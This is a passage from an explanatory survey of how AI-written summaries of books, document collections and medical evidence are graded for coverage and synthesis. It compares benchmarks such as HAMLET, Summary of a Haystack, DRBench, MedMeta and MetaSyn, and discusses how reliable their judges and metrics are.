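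Deng and colleagues found this pattern in all six models in their main comparison, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For facts about events, the models recalled 77% to 95% of the roots, 43% to 64% of the branches and 15% to 38% of the leaves. Details from the middle of a book were most likely to be missing. Longer answers did not contain a larger share of the key facts, so short answers alone don't explain the missing details.

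Three graduate students checked the automatic steps. They agreed with GPT-4o on 90.3% of the facts it had judged significant and on over 99% of those it had judged supported or objective. They considered 98.2% of the questions answerable from the right piece of the book. They also labeled whether 600 key facts appeared in the models' answers. GPT-4o matched those labels 98.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote of three crowdworkers. A model can evidently tell whether a summary contains particular facts once someone has chosen them.

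The score does not directly apply to an ordinary book summary, because each answer responds to a question about one short passage. Nobody would expect a 600-word summary of a novel to contain 15% of its leaves. A grader could still use the trees for whole-book summaries by counting only the roots, but the roots of a novel's 25 or so pieces aren't necessarily its 25 most important facts.

### Answering questions from the summary

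Another approach is to test whether someone who has only the summary can answer questions about the book. Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *BookAsSumQA*, automated this for summaries that focus on one aspect of a novel, such as its romance or its mystery. They used 30 novels from BookSum, and the method works as follows:

1. Software cuts the novel into pieces of 1,200 characters.
2. GPT-4o mini finds the characters, events and ideas in each piece. It describes how they are related and rates the importance of each relationship from 1 to 10.
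3. The software merges the results into one network for the whole book. If a relationship appears in several pieces, it adds up the ratings.
4. It keeps up to 100 relationships with a total of 10 or more, and GPT-4o mini writes a question and answer about each.
5. For each of 14 aspects, the software picks the five questions whose keywords are closest to the name of the aspect.
6. A model answers the questions using only the summary, or says that it doesn't know. ROUGE-1 and two similar measures compare its answers with the stored ones.

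Adding up the ratings favors whatever a book mentions often. If Marta and a neighbor chat in ten scenes rated 1 each, their relationship totals 10, which is enough for it to become a question. If Joren and the notary appear together only once, when they forge the deed, and the model rates that scene 9, the total for their relationship is too low.

Every aspect also gets five questions, even when it doesn't suit the book. For *Vanity Fair*, a realistic novel about English society, one of the "fantasy" questions is about the friendship between George and Rawdon. A fantasy-focused summary could reasonably say that the novel contains no fantasy, but it would then fail this question.

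The results don't yet show that the method measures coverage. Of seven summarization systems, six had ROUGE-1 scores between 20.6 and 22.5 out of 100, and the seventh, GraphRAG, scored 14.7. When Miyazato and colleagues had the same systems write general summaries and compared them with BookSum's human-written ones, GraphRAG had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 25.4. Both rankings rely on shared wording, which is a poor measure of content, so neither is clearly right. Miyazato and colleagues have not compared their scores with human judgments, the obvious way to settle the question. A model may also answer some questions about these classics from memory.

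### Changing the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes a fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely, instead of searching the summary for that fact.

Suppose the fact is that Marta takes the ferry. Software changes "ferry" to "train" in the source and leaves the summary as it is. A language model then calculates how likely it would be to write that exact summary after reading each version of the source. If the summary mentions the ferry, it should be less likely with the altered source. If it doesn't mention how Marta travels, the change should make little difference.

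drop = average log-probability per token with the original source − the same average with the altered source

With invented numbers, the two cases might look like this:

summary with the ferry: −1.20 − (−1.35) = 0.15

summary without it: −1.30 − (−1.31) = 0.01

A small drop suggests an omission. The result can depend on the replacement, so the method averages the drop over up to three replacements, such as "train", "bus" and "plane".

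Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained a fact that the other omitted or stated more vaguely. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share of primary schools". They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives 0.5. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reached 0.764 to 0.825, while an entailment model used to check the summary for the fact reached 0.640.

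Two control tests support the method's logic. With one replacement per fact, AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779, but it fell to 0.533 to 0.553 when the software used replacements meant for other facts. Deleting the target fact worked about as well as replacing it, while deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to random guessing.

A third control tested small wording changes in the source, such as replacing "simple" with "straightforward". These edits should hardly matter, but they also changed the likelihood of the summaries. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted this effect, AUROC was only 0.591 to 0.624. The method therefore responds partly to shared wording. This is a serious weakness, because an abstract summary that states a fact in its own words could appear to omit it.

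The test also used far less text than a book contains, since the model saw at most 3,500 characters of each source, or roughly two pages. A novel may mention the ferry in a dozen places, and the software would have to change all of them consistently. Checking every fact would also take a lot of computation. HAMLET has about 1,400 key facts per novel, so rereading a 101,000-token book once for each would mean processing about 140 million tokens per summary. Someone still has to choose the facts, because Karkehabadi and colleagues explicitly leave that step out of the method.

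### Who decides what is important?

Human summaries are a natural standard because they record what people chose to include when space was short. Several editors usually work on each Wikipedia plot summary, so these summaries depend less on one person's taste. But the editors write for people who want the complete plot, while a reader deciding whether to buy the novel wants a different summary, preferably without the ending. Covering all chapters evenly isn't always best, either. If the last fifth of a novel overturns everything before it, a good summary may need to give that part more space.

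Experts often disagree about which information is important, even in their own field. For *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 experts rated how important it is for a summary to answer certain questions, such as what treatment a medical trial tested. The average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical trials, but only 0.26 for related work sections in language research and 0.16 for discussions in astrophysics papers. The researchers suggest that meetings and trials have clearer conventions about what a summary should contain. They did not test fiction, where these conventions are probably weaker than for trial reports.

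Human summaries also have gaps. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the collection with more discrepancies, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some of these omissions may have been deliberate, since a concise note can properly leave things out. But a grader who used the notes as an answer key would penalize a model for including a fact that the clinician had forgotten.

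Using many human summaries can reduce the influence of any one writer. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions with clinician-written summaries to predict which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would reflect in the summary. For a new AI-written summary, the small model picks the 100 most important sentences in the record, and a model judge checks which of them the summary leaves out.

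Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5 mini rated importance. Both clinicians agreed on an average of 2.8, compared with 0.7. So in this test, learning importance from people's past choices worked better than having a model rate it. The clinicians did not search the full records for omissions that both methods had missed, so the share of omissions caught is unknown. Far less training material of this kind exists for books, because human summaries of them are scarce.

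### When a model writes the answer key

For new books, it is often most practical to have a model list the key facts. Its reading mistakes then become part of the standard, as they do when a judge relies on a digest. HAMLET checks whether each key fact is supported only by looking at the piece of the novel it came from, so the notary's lie about the sale could still become a key fact. A summary that correctly described the forgery would then lose a coverage point.

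HAMLET's key can also miss a theme that builds up through small hints, as hierarchical merging can, because GPT-4o processes only one piece of the text at a time. The expert check couldn't reveal such gaps, because the experts judged only facts that GPT-4o had already proposed. Their 90.3% agreement on significance shows that most of the chosen facts belonged in the key, but it doesn't measure how many important facts GPT-4o left out.

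A summarizer that shares the gaps would not be penalized for them. HAMLET tested GPT-4o among other models, but there is no obvious sign that it benefited, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had slightly higher overall recall (0.403 against 0.398). Both could still have benefited compared with a human writer. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, 13 models had broadly similar priorities when they summarized the same texts, but those priorities correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings. The models' own ratings of importance also did not closely match their summaries (the highest correlation was 0.56), so a model asked to list key facts may choose different ones from those it would put in a summary.

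*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much a model-written key can miss. It compared grading criteria that GPT-5.6 wrote for legal reviews of company documents with criteria written by experienced professionals. Each of the four test tasks had 5 to 17 documents and 58 to 73 expert criteria, such as stating that a contract was worth $43.2 million. GPT-5.6 went through the documents in several ways, for instance by contract clause and by following a name from one document to the next. Its full list of candidate criteria contained 87.6% of the expert criteria on average.

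The full list was too long to be a practical key, so software ranked the candidates without access to the experts' criteria. The top 60 contained 34.9% of what the experts wanted. Choosing 60 candidates using the experts' criteria would have kept the full list's 87.6%. Most of the loss therefore came from selection, not from material the model missed.

The ranking was crude, however, because it favored candidates that resembled many others. A rare but vital point would rank low, like the single forgery scene in BookAsSumQA. A current model asked to choose the 60 most important criteria might do much better. GPT-5.6 also labeled which criteria matched, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

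If the result holds for novels, it would make sense for a model to propose a long list of facts and for people who have read the book to choose from it. Some readers would have to write down the essential facts before seeing the list, to find out what it lacks. No one seems to have done this for an answer key covering a whole book. Researchers can avoid the problem only by planting the key facts in the source, so they know in advance what a complete summary should contain.

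## Multi-document tests with a known answer

Researchers can write an answer key of important facts first, then have a model generate sources that contain those facts. A grader can then check a summary against the key without reading the sources.

*Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) uses collections of about 100 short documents for this kind of test. The name refers to needle-in-a-haystack tests, where a model has to find one unrelated sentence in a long text. Here, the model has to find several related facts, summarize them and cite the documents that contain each one.

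### From a topic to 100 documents

The test works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a topic, such as three students preparing for an exam. A model suggests about ten subtopics, such as managing stress.
2. For each subtopic, the model writes roughly five to ten specific facts, which Laban and colleagues call insights. Each should mention a number, a date or a name and belong to only one subtopic.
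3. Software picks a random set of these facts, and a model writes a document of about 750 words that includes them. This is repeated until there are about 100 documents, with each fact in at least five of them.
4. A model turns each subtopic into a query, such as what the students say about managing stress.
5. The model under test receives the query and the documents. It has to write a bulleted summary and cite documents by number. The prompt also tells it how many bullet points to write, which is the number of facts planted for that subtopic.

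The answer key is correct only if the documents contain the planted facts. For news articles, a model checked each document for missing facts and for facts that belonged in other documents, then revised it up to five times. For conversations, a model wrote one short chapter per fact and tried again if a second model couldn't find the fact. These checks are fairly easy because the model reads only one short text at a time.

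Laban and colleagues made five collections of conversations and five of news articles. The ten collections average 93,000 tokens and 62 planted facts, and have 92 queries in total. The researchers expect some errors to remain in the documents, so even a perfect system probably couldn't get a perfect score.

### Coverage, citation and joint scores

The coverage score is the average over all the facts planted for the subtopic. A fact counts 100 if a bullet point covers it fully, 50 if one covers it partly and 0 if none does.

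The citation score compares the documents a bullet point cites with those that contain the fact. Precision is the share of cited documents that contain the fact, and recall is the share of fact-containing documents that the bullet point cites. Each fact's score is the F1 of the two, and the summary's citation score is the average over the facts the summary covers.

Laban and colleagues give an example with three planted facts about exam stress:

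| Planted fact | Documents containing it | Documents cited | Coverage | Precision | Recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student suggests a 5-minute break after every 25 minutes of study (the Pomodoro technique) | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | 79, 80 | 100 | 50% | 20% | 29 |
| A student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 50 | 80% | 67% | 73 |
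| A student does 10 minutes of deep breathing before bed | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | none | 0 | – | – | – |

The summary mentions Calm but not the 15 minutes each morning, so it gets half credit for that fact. Its overall scores are:

coverage = (100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50

citation = (29 + 73) / 2 = 51

The joint score multiplies coverage by citation F1 for each fact and then takes the average:

joint = (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0) / 3 = 21.8

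Multiplying the two overall scores would give 25.5 instead. The joint score is lower because the fact with full coverage has the worse citations.

The summary's third bullet point, about the value of a structured schedule, matches none of the planted facts and doesn't affect any of the scores. An invented bullet point wouldn't affect them either, so the joint score can't replace a check of faithfulness.

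### A judge that never sees the documents

To grade coverage, a model judge receives one planted fact and the summary's bullet points. It decides whether any bullet point covers the fact and, if so, which one. Software then compares the citations with the list of documents that contain the fact.

The judge therefore reads a few hundred words and a worked example but none of the documents. This largely removes the circularity problem, because even a judge that understands long texts poorly can tell whether a sentence mentions a breathing exercise.

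Two of the researchers and two professional annotators first tested the method by hand, checking 35 summaries for 240 planted facts. The average correlation between their coverage scores was 0.77. When they agreed that a summary covered a fact, they chose the same bullet point 95% of the time.

The professional annotators then graded 200 summaries, which took 13 hours and cost $325. GPT-4o graded the same summaries for $6.90, and its coverage scores correlated with theirs at 0.72. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better (0.75) but cost $15.10 and had strict usage limits, so Laban and colleagues chose GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was cheaper than GPT-4o, but its correlation was only 0.50.

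A judge's scores can correlate highly with annotators' scores and still be consistently too high. GPT-4o's coverage scores were about 6 points higher than the annotators' on average. The difference was about 10 points for summaries by GPT-4o and 1 point for those by GPT-3.5, so the judge exaggerated the gap between these two models. Bias toward its own writing probably isn't the reason, since Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judges, overrated GPT-4o's summaries by about as much.

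### What the scores showed in 2024

Laban and colleagues tested nine models on the full collections. They also used a search tool to select up to 15,000 tokens of documents for each query. They made an ideal selection by using the answer key to choose the documents with the most relevant facts. The table shows five of the models and the human estimate.

| Writer | Coverage, all documents | Citation, all documents | Joint, all documents | Joint, best search tool | Joint, ideal selection |
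|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.4 | 32.8 | 21.0 | 28.7 | 34.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.9 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 20.6 | 28.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 56.1 |

Seven of the nine models had joint scores below 20 on the full collections, mainly because their citations were poor. Claude 3 Opus had the highest coverage but cited the right documents much less reliably than Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o's joint score rose from 11.4 to 24.1 when the relevant documents came last.

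The human score of 56.1 comes from ten summaries written by two people, who took up to two hours for each. They saw only the relevant documents, about 15,000 tokens instead of roughly 100,000, so their score isn't comparable with the scores for full collections. The fair comparison is with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 44.6, the highest of any model given an ideal selection of documents.

People also led only because of their citations. They scored 74.5 on coverage, while Claude 3 Opus scored 81.4 with the ideal selection. In the earlier check, the judge overrated Claude 3 Opus's coverage by about 6 points, which would account for most of the difference. Nobody measured the judge's error on human summaries. Still, the best models of 2024 seem to have found about as many of the planted facts as people did.

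### Newer models

More recent scores come from a smaller version of the test in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which used 20 documents per query, with each fact in three of them. When all 20 documents were in one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a joint score of 31.2, OpenAI's o3 had 30.7, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 29.3 and GPT-4o had 23.9. When the documents arrived two at a time over ten turns of a conversation, every model scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 24.9 and GPT-4o to 10.6.

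Gemini 2.5's lower score doesn't mean it is worse than Gemini 1.5, because the two tests differ in size and in the number of citations to find. GPT-4o was tested on both and scored about twice as high on the smaller one, though the version used there may have been newer. On the smaller test, the best model of early 2025 scored only about 7 points higher than GPT-4o.

Joint scores for 2026 models are hard to find. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the 92 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and other models, but to study how much performance drops when a model receives a task in stages. Summarization was the most stable of their six task types, but the summaries weren't necessarily good, since a score that starts low can't drop much.

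Other studies use the same documents but score summaries differently. *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (2025) measures how much a summary's content overlaps with a reference summary's, so its results can't be compared with joint scores. Contamination is a growing concern because the documents and answer keys have been public since 2024, and newer models may have seen them in training. Researchers can generate new collections, however, which they can't do with novels.

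### Penalizing what doesn't belong

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, addressed two weaknesses of the original test by not telling the models how many points to write and by counting the bullet points that matched no planted fact. They used the same documents in sets of 2 to 10. Their judge checked whether the bullet point covered the planted fact and whether the fact covered the bullet point, and the worse result counted, so a bullet point could lose credit for adding a detail that wasn't in the answer key.

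Depending on the model and the number of documents, up to 45% of the points in news summaries and 75% of those in conversation summaries matched nothing in the key. Most of these points weren't invented, although Belem and colleagues call them hallucinated. When the researchers compared more than 700 points with the documents, most errors were generic remarks or information about another subtopic. Of the 55 GPT-4o errors they found in one set of news summaries, about 22% distorted a detail and none was a complete fabrication.

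The results also depend on how a study treats partial coverage. Some planted facts contain several pieces of information, so a bullet point can easily include one and miss another. Belem and colleagues counted partial coverage as correct, and report that this choice made less than 5% difference for news but about 30% for conversations.

They also asked for summaries of subtopics that the documents never discuss, which is easy to do when the contents are known. The right answer was "No insights found". GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases and GPT-3.5 in up to 79%. The original test can't detect this problem because every query in it has an answer.

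*DRBench* (2025), by a team from ServiceNow Research and several Canadian universities, applies the method to research agents, which are models that search for information and write reports in many steps. Its 100 tasks are about fictional companies. The relevant facts are in generated emails, chats, spreadsheets and other files, along with distractors, which are plausible facts that don't help to answer the question. Some relevant facts are on real web pages instead. The two main scores are:

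insight recall = relevant facts in the report / all relevant facts

distractor avoidance = 1 − (distractors in the report / all distractors)

An agent could get perfect recall by copying every file into its report. To prevent this, the judge reads at most five more points than there are relevant facts. If a task has 11 relevant facts, the judge reads only the first 16 points. Four people checked 264 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 91.3% of them.

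OpenAI's Deep Research agent, using GPT-5, found 42.0% of the relevant facts when it received the files directly. The project's own agent found 38.9% with GPT-5, or 36.5% when it had to search the company's apps for the files. Part of the shortfall comes from facts on web pages, which the project's agents never found.

Distractor avoidance is a weaker measure of quality, because an empty report would score 100%. Every agent in the main comparisons scored above 91%, including one based on GPT-4o that found only 13.2% of the relevant facts.

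Recall in *DRBench* is also stricter than the coverage score in *Summary of a Haystack*. One planted fact was that 85% of a grocer's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024. A report by Llama 3.1 405B gave the percentage without the date and got no credit, but it would probably have received half credit under the older *Summary of a Haystack* rules.

### The price of a known answer

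When a test uses planted facts, its designers decide in advance which facts are important. Every fact in the answer key counts equally, whether it is the students' main study method or one student's breathing exercise. The model is also given the number of bullet points to write, so it has to find the facts but hardly has to choose between them. Choosing may be the harder part, as it was when Karkehabadi and colleagues tested model-written grading criteria.

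Repetition makes the facts easier to find. If a fact is in 6 of 100 documents, a random selection of 15 documents will include it about 63% of the time. This helps explain why GPT-4o still scored 54.0 on coverage when Laban and colleagues gave it a random selection of about that size. A fact in only one document would be included 15% of the time. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether a model would notice a crucial detail that appears in only one document, such as a forged signature on a deed.

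The documents are also simpler than real ones. A model wrote each one separately, so they don't refer to each other, and later documents never correct earlier ones. The planted facts don't contradict each other either, whereas real sources often do. Laban and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and note that in reality some students might like the Pomodoro technique and others might not. A summarizer would then have to report the disagreement, which a list of separate facts can't represent.

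Requiring each fact to include a number, a date or a name makes grading more reliable, but it excludes much of what makes novels hard to summarize, such as inferring from an insult that a character's mother was cruel or tracing a theme through dozens of small hints. A low score on planted facts is good evidence that a system misses information or cites it badly, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can summarize a real collection, where nobody has marked the important facts in advance.

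## Grading syntheses of real document collections

When real documents contradict each other, a summary of them has to be a synthesis, combining their findings into a conclusion that may not appear in any one document. The writer has to weigh the evidence, reconcile conflicting findings, and attribute each finding to its source.

Suppose five trials tested whether a herbal tea lowers blood pressure:

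| Trial | Participants | Average drop compared with a placebo | Authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 9 points | The tea works |
| B | 50 | 8 points | The tea works |
| C | 60 | 7 points | The tea works |
| D | 850 | 0.5 points | No clear effect |
| E | 1,000 | 0 points | No effect |

A model writes, "Herbal tea lowers blood pressure. In one trial, the drop was 9 points. Two other trials found drops of 7 and 8 points, and two found no effect." Every sentence has support in some source, and the first matches the conclusion of trial A. A metric that scores each sentence against retrieved passages and keeps the highest score would pass the whole summary.

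The first sentence is still wrong as a conclusion about all five trials. Researchers usually combine trials in a meta-analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to more precise results. Weighting each trial by its number of participants comes close to this:

average drop = (40 × 9 + 50 × 8 + 60 × 7 + 850 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0) / 2,000 = 0.8 points

If people's readings have a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error on this average is about 1.1 points, so the tea may do nothing. The three-to-two majority of trials in favor of the tea is misleading, and so is the unweighted average drop of 4.9 points.

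The trials might also disagree because they studied different kinds of patients. If the three small trials had recruited only people with very high blood pressure, all five results could be right, and a good synthesis would point this out. It would also mention that the 9-point drop comes from a trial of 40 people.

### Does the conclusion follow the evidence?

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, turned this idea into a test. They treated the right conclusion as a weighted average of the findings z in the n source documents, where a is the weight of each document:

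expected conclusion = (a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ) / n

The researchers used two collections in which the expected conclusion is known. One has critics' reviews of 9,095 films, and the share of positive reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes determines how favorable a summary should be. The other has about 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international nonprofit. Each is an exhaustive study of the evidence on a medical question and includes a written summary and a meta-analysis. A summary should report a significant effect only if the meta-analysis found one.

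For the films, a small model measured how positive each summary was. For GPT-4's summaries, these measurements had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of a film's reviews that were positive, compared with 0.84 for human-written summaries and 0.44 to 0.79 for other models' summaries. GPT-4's summaries were about four times as long as the human-written ones, which may have raised their correlation.

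The medical results are harder to interpret because the software used to grade them, RobotReviewer, makes many mistakes. DeYoung and colleagues used it to label whether each summary reported a significant effect, then compared the labels with the meta-analyses. GPT-4's summaries got an F1 of 0.63, averaged over the two possible labels, and human-written ones got 0.58. One human-written summary states that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom" in children with migraine, which agrees with the meta-analysis, but RobotReviewer labeled it as reporting no significant difference. Its labels for the human-written summaries were right 68.6% of the time. Only about a third of the reviews had found a significant effect, so always choosing "no significant effect" would have been right about as often.

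It is more informative to change the sources and see whether the conclusion changes when it should. DeYoung and colleagues did this in two ways:

- *Order.* They shuffled the documents up to 100 times. The order shouldn't affect the conclusion, but it did for most models. GPT-4 was among the more stable ones.
- *Composition.* They removed 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of a film's positive reviews, and then did the same with the negative ones. The summaries changed too little. For GPT-4, the correlation between the reviews and the summary fell from 0.90 to 0.68.

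In 139 medical reviews with conflicting evidence, researchers removed trials so that the result of the meta-analysis should reverse. GPT-4's summaries then matched the new result only 53% of the time, possibly because the model remembered the published conclusions. RobotReviewer's mistakes also affect this figure.

A grader could use the same test on the tea trials by removing trials D and E. The average drop would then be 7.9 points, and the summary should conclude that the tea works. If a model reaches the same conclusion with and without those trials, it isn't weighing the evidence.

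DeYoung and colleagues also had models write several summaries and kept one that matched the expected conclusion. For the medical reviews, they estimated that conclusion by a majority vote of the trials. With Pegasus, an older summarization model, F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.63, but the method found no suitable summary for 36% of the reviews. A majority vote can also pick the wrong conclusion, as it would for the tea.

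### Metrics that misrank medical summaries

Cochrane reviews also provide evidence on the graders. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, studied six systems trained to write a review's conclusions from the abstracts of its studies. Two people with undergraduate training in biomedicine compared 597 of the systems' summaries with the reviewers' conclusions. They noted whether each summary was fluent, covered the same patients, treatment and outcome, and reported the same direction of effect with the same confidence. Separately, five raters made 452 pairwise comparisons, each time choosing the summary that better reflected the reviewers' conclusions.

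For individual summaries, the usual metrics barely correlated with human grades. ROUGE and BERTScore had correlations between -0.04 and 0.04 with every quality that people graded. Delta-EI, which was designed to compare the direction of the evidence, had a correlation of only -0.06 with human judgments of direction (negative is better). The best result was 0.36, for a new metric that checks whether two summaries mention the same patients, treatments and outcomes. That was its correlation with human judgments of the same overlap, and it did not predict other judgments well.

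The metrics also ranked the systems differently from people. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

| System | ROUGE | Patients, treatment and outcome | Direction of effect | Raters' overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

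SciSpace ranked second by ROUGE but last by the raters' preferences. Those preferences are not a safe standard either. The raters ranked ITTC-2 second overall, although it was the worst of the six systems at reporting whether a treatment works. It was also the most fluent, and Wang and colleagues suggest that poor fluency or a wrong patient group may be easier to notice than a wrong effect. With only six systems, the exact order is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters' choices, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original.

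Wang and colleagues also found that the systems reused stock phrases. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, and up to 90% of the long repeated phrases also appeared in the summaries used for training. One example is "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A system that writes this about every treatment will often be right, since most Cochrane reviews in DeYoung and colleagues' data found no significant effect. A grader has to look at many summaries by the same system to detect this repetition, because comparing one summary at a time with its reference can't reveal it.

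Later work found that model judges do better than these metrics. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factuality when the summaries were judged against the papers' abstracts. Several metrics designed to measure factuality correlated only weakly with human judgments.

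Judges can also compare a model's conclusion with a published one. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had models write conclusions for 81 meta-analyses, and three model judges scored each conclusion out of 5 for agreement with the original. On a sample from 20 meta-analyses, the judges' scores correlated at up to 0.81 with those of nine people trained in pharmacy, biology or health sciences. This is a good result, though the experts had only about two years of experience and graded conclusions from only two related models.

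Gemini 2.5 Flash with retrieved abstracts had the highest average score, 3.17. The same model scored 2.10 when it received only the title of the meta-analysis, so it earned about two thirds of that score without any evidence. It may have known the published results or guessed them from the topic. Ha and colleagues had also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the meta-analyses, keeping only those whose conclusions it judged could be inferred from the abstracts.

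In another test, Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the abstracts. Every model's average score fell to about 1 point, because the models accepted the false evidence and drew the opposite conclusions. Ha and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, but a summarizer normally has to report what its sources contain, so whether the models did anything wrong is debatable. The result is encouraging for grading, because the judges gave the reversed conclusions low scores.

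### Grading only the conclusion

A grader can avoid judging prose by turning the conclusion into a multiple-choice question. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) uses 284 such questions, based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each asks how an outcome, such as the number of strokes, compares between two treatments, and the possible answers are higher, lower, the same, uncertain effect and not enough data. Models received the same studies as the reviewers, sometimes only as abstracts, and software checked whether their answers matched the reviews' conclusions.

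The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4%. Models did best when a treatment clearly raised or lowered an outcome. They did worst when the reviewers considered the effect uncertain, and often gave a definite answer in those cases. Belem and colleagues found a similar problem in tests with planted facts, where models often summarized subtopics that the documents never discussed.

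Polzak and colleagues also found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when all of the individual studies supported the reviewers' answer and 41.2% of the time when none did. A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports alone. For example, several trials may each be too small to show an effect but show one when combined. Reviewers may also decide that studies reporting a benefit are too weak to trust.

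The drop from 92.5% to 41.2% probably overstates the difficulty of synthesis. DeepSeek V3 also determined which studies agreed with the reviewers, by answering each question from one study at a time. If it misread a study, that study counted as disagreeing. Some questions may rest on only one study, and in those cases the model answered nearly the same question twice. A fairer comparison would use human labels for what each study found.

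Newer research agents also have to find the studies. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) collected 422 meta-analyses from the Nature group of journals and tested systems on 86 of them. The systems searched 140,585 articles, chose the relevant ones and wrote a report. A model judge, GPT-5.5, then classified the report's main conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and compared this with the published conclusion. The table shows six of the twelve set-ups.

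| System | Relevant studies listed | Conclusion in the right direction | Organization (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, one prompt | 48.5% | 61.6% | 2.56 |
| GPT-5.4, one prompt | 48.4% | 55.8% | 2.65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one prompt | 51.2% | 51.2% | 3.12 |
| ProtoMA, with separate screening | 39.3% | 59.3% | 3.95 |
| GPT-Researcher | 30.3% | 52.3% | 4.07 |
| Open Deep Research | 27.2% | 51.2% | 3.92 |

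GPT-Researcher wrote the best-organized reports, but nearly half of them reached a conclusion in the wrong direction. The differences between systems in getting the direction right are small, given that a single report changes a system's result by more than a percentage point. Still, there is no evidence in the scores that a well-organized report is more likely to be right.

Even when GPT-5.4 received all the relevant studies and nothing else, it listed only 48.0% of them in its report. Xie and colleagues recorded which articles each system received, so they could tell whether the search had missed a study or the model had read it and left it out. A grader can't determine this from the finished report alone.

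They also checked how well their automatic scores matched people's judgments. Eight students compared 90 pairs of reports with the published answers. The students agreed with each other on the direction of the conclusion in 93.5% of cases, and the automatic score agreed with them in 91.2%. For the rules a report used to include studies, agreement between the score and the students was only 61.3%. A model can reliably recognize the direction of a stated conclusion when it has the right answer, but this doesn't mean it could work out that answer from the studies.

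### Checklists of required facts

A research report has to contain more than the right conclusion, so graders often use a checklist of key facts, called nuggets. For the tea trials, the nuggets might be that three small trials found a drop, that the two largest trials found no clear effect, and that the combined effect is close to zero. The last nugget matters most, because without it the misleading summary of the trials could get almost full marks.

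The method comes from tests of question answering and from the Pyramid method for summaries. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) brings together seven collections of this kind, with 334 topics. The average number of nuggets per topic ranges from 6 to 30 across collections. *CoverageBench* scores search results instead of finished reports, since a report can't include a fact that the search failed to find. The same nugget lists can be used to grade both.

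One of the seven collections, RAGTIME, shows how people grade finished reports. It comes from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Systems search news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, then write a report of several paragraphs with citations. People wrote the nuggets as questions and answers, using articles that the competing systems had found. Annotators then labeled the reports' sentences by whether the cited articles support them and which nugget each one correctly covers.

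The nuggets came from articles that the systems had found, so the list may leave out facts that every system missed. Nobody can read all four million articles in the collection to look for such facts. A new system that finds a fact missing from the list would get no credit for it.

To score searches, Samuel and colleagues also needed to know which articles contain each nugget, so they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, make 686,576 yes-or-no decisions. The model found 72% of the matches between articles and nuggets that were implied by the annotators' labels. The researchers checked 60 of the matches it missed, and the article really contained the nugget in only 17 of them.

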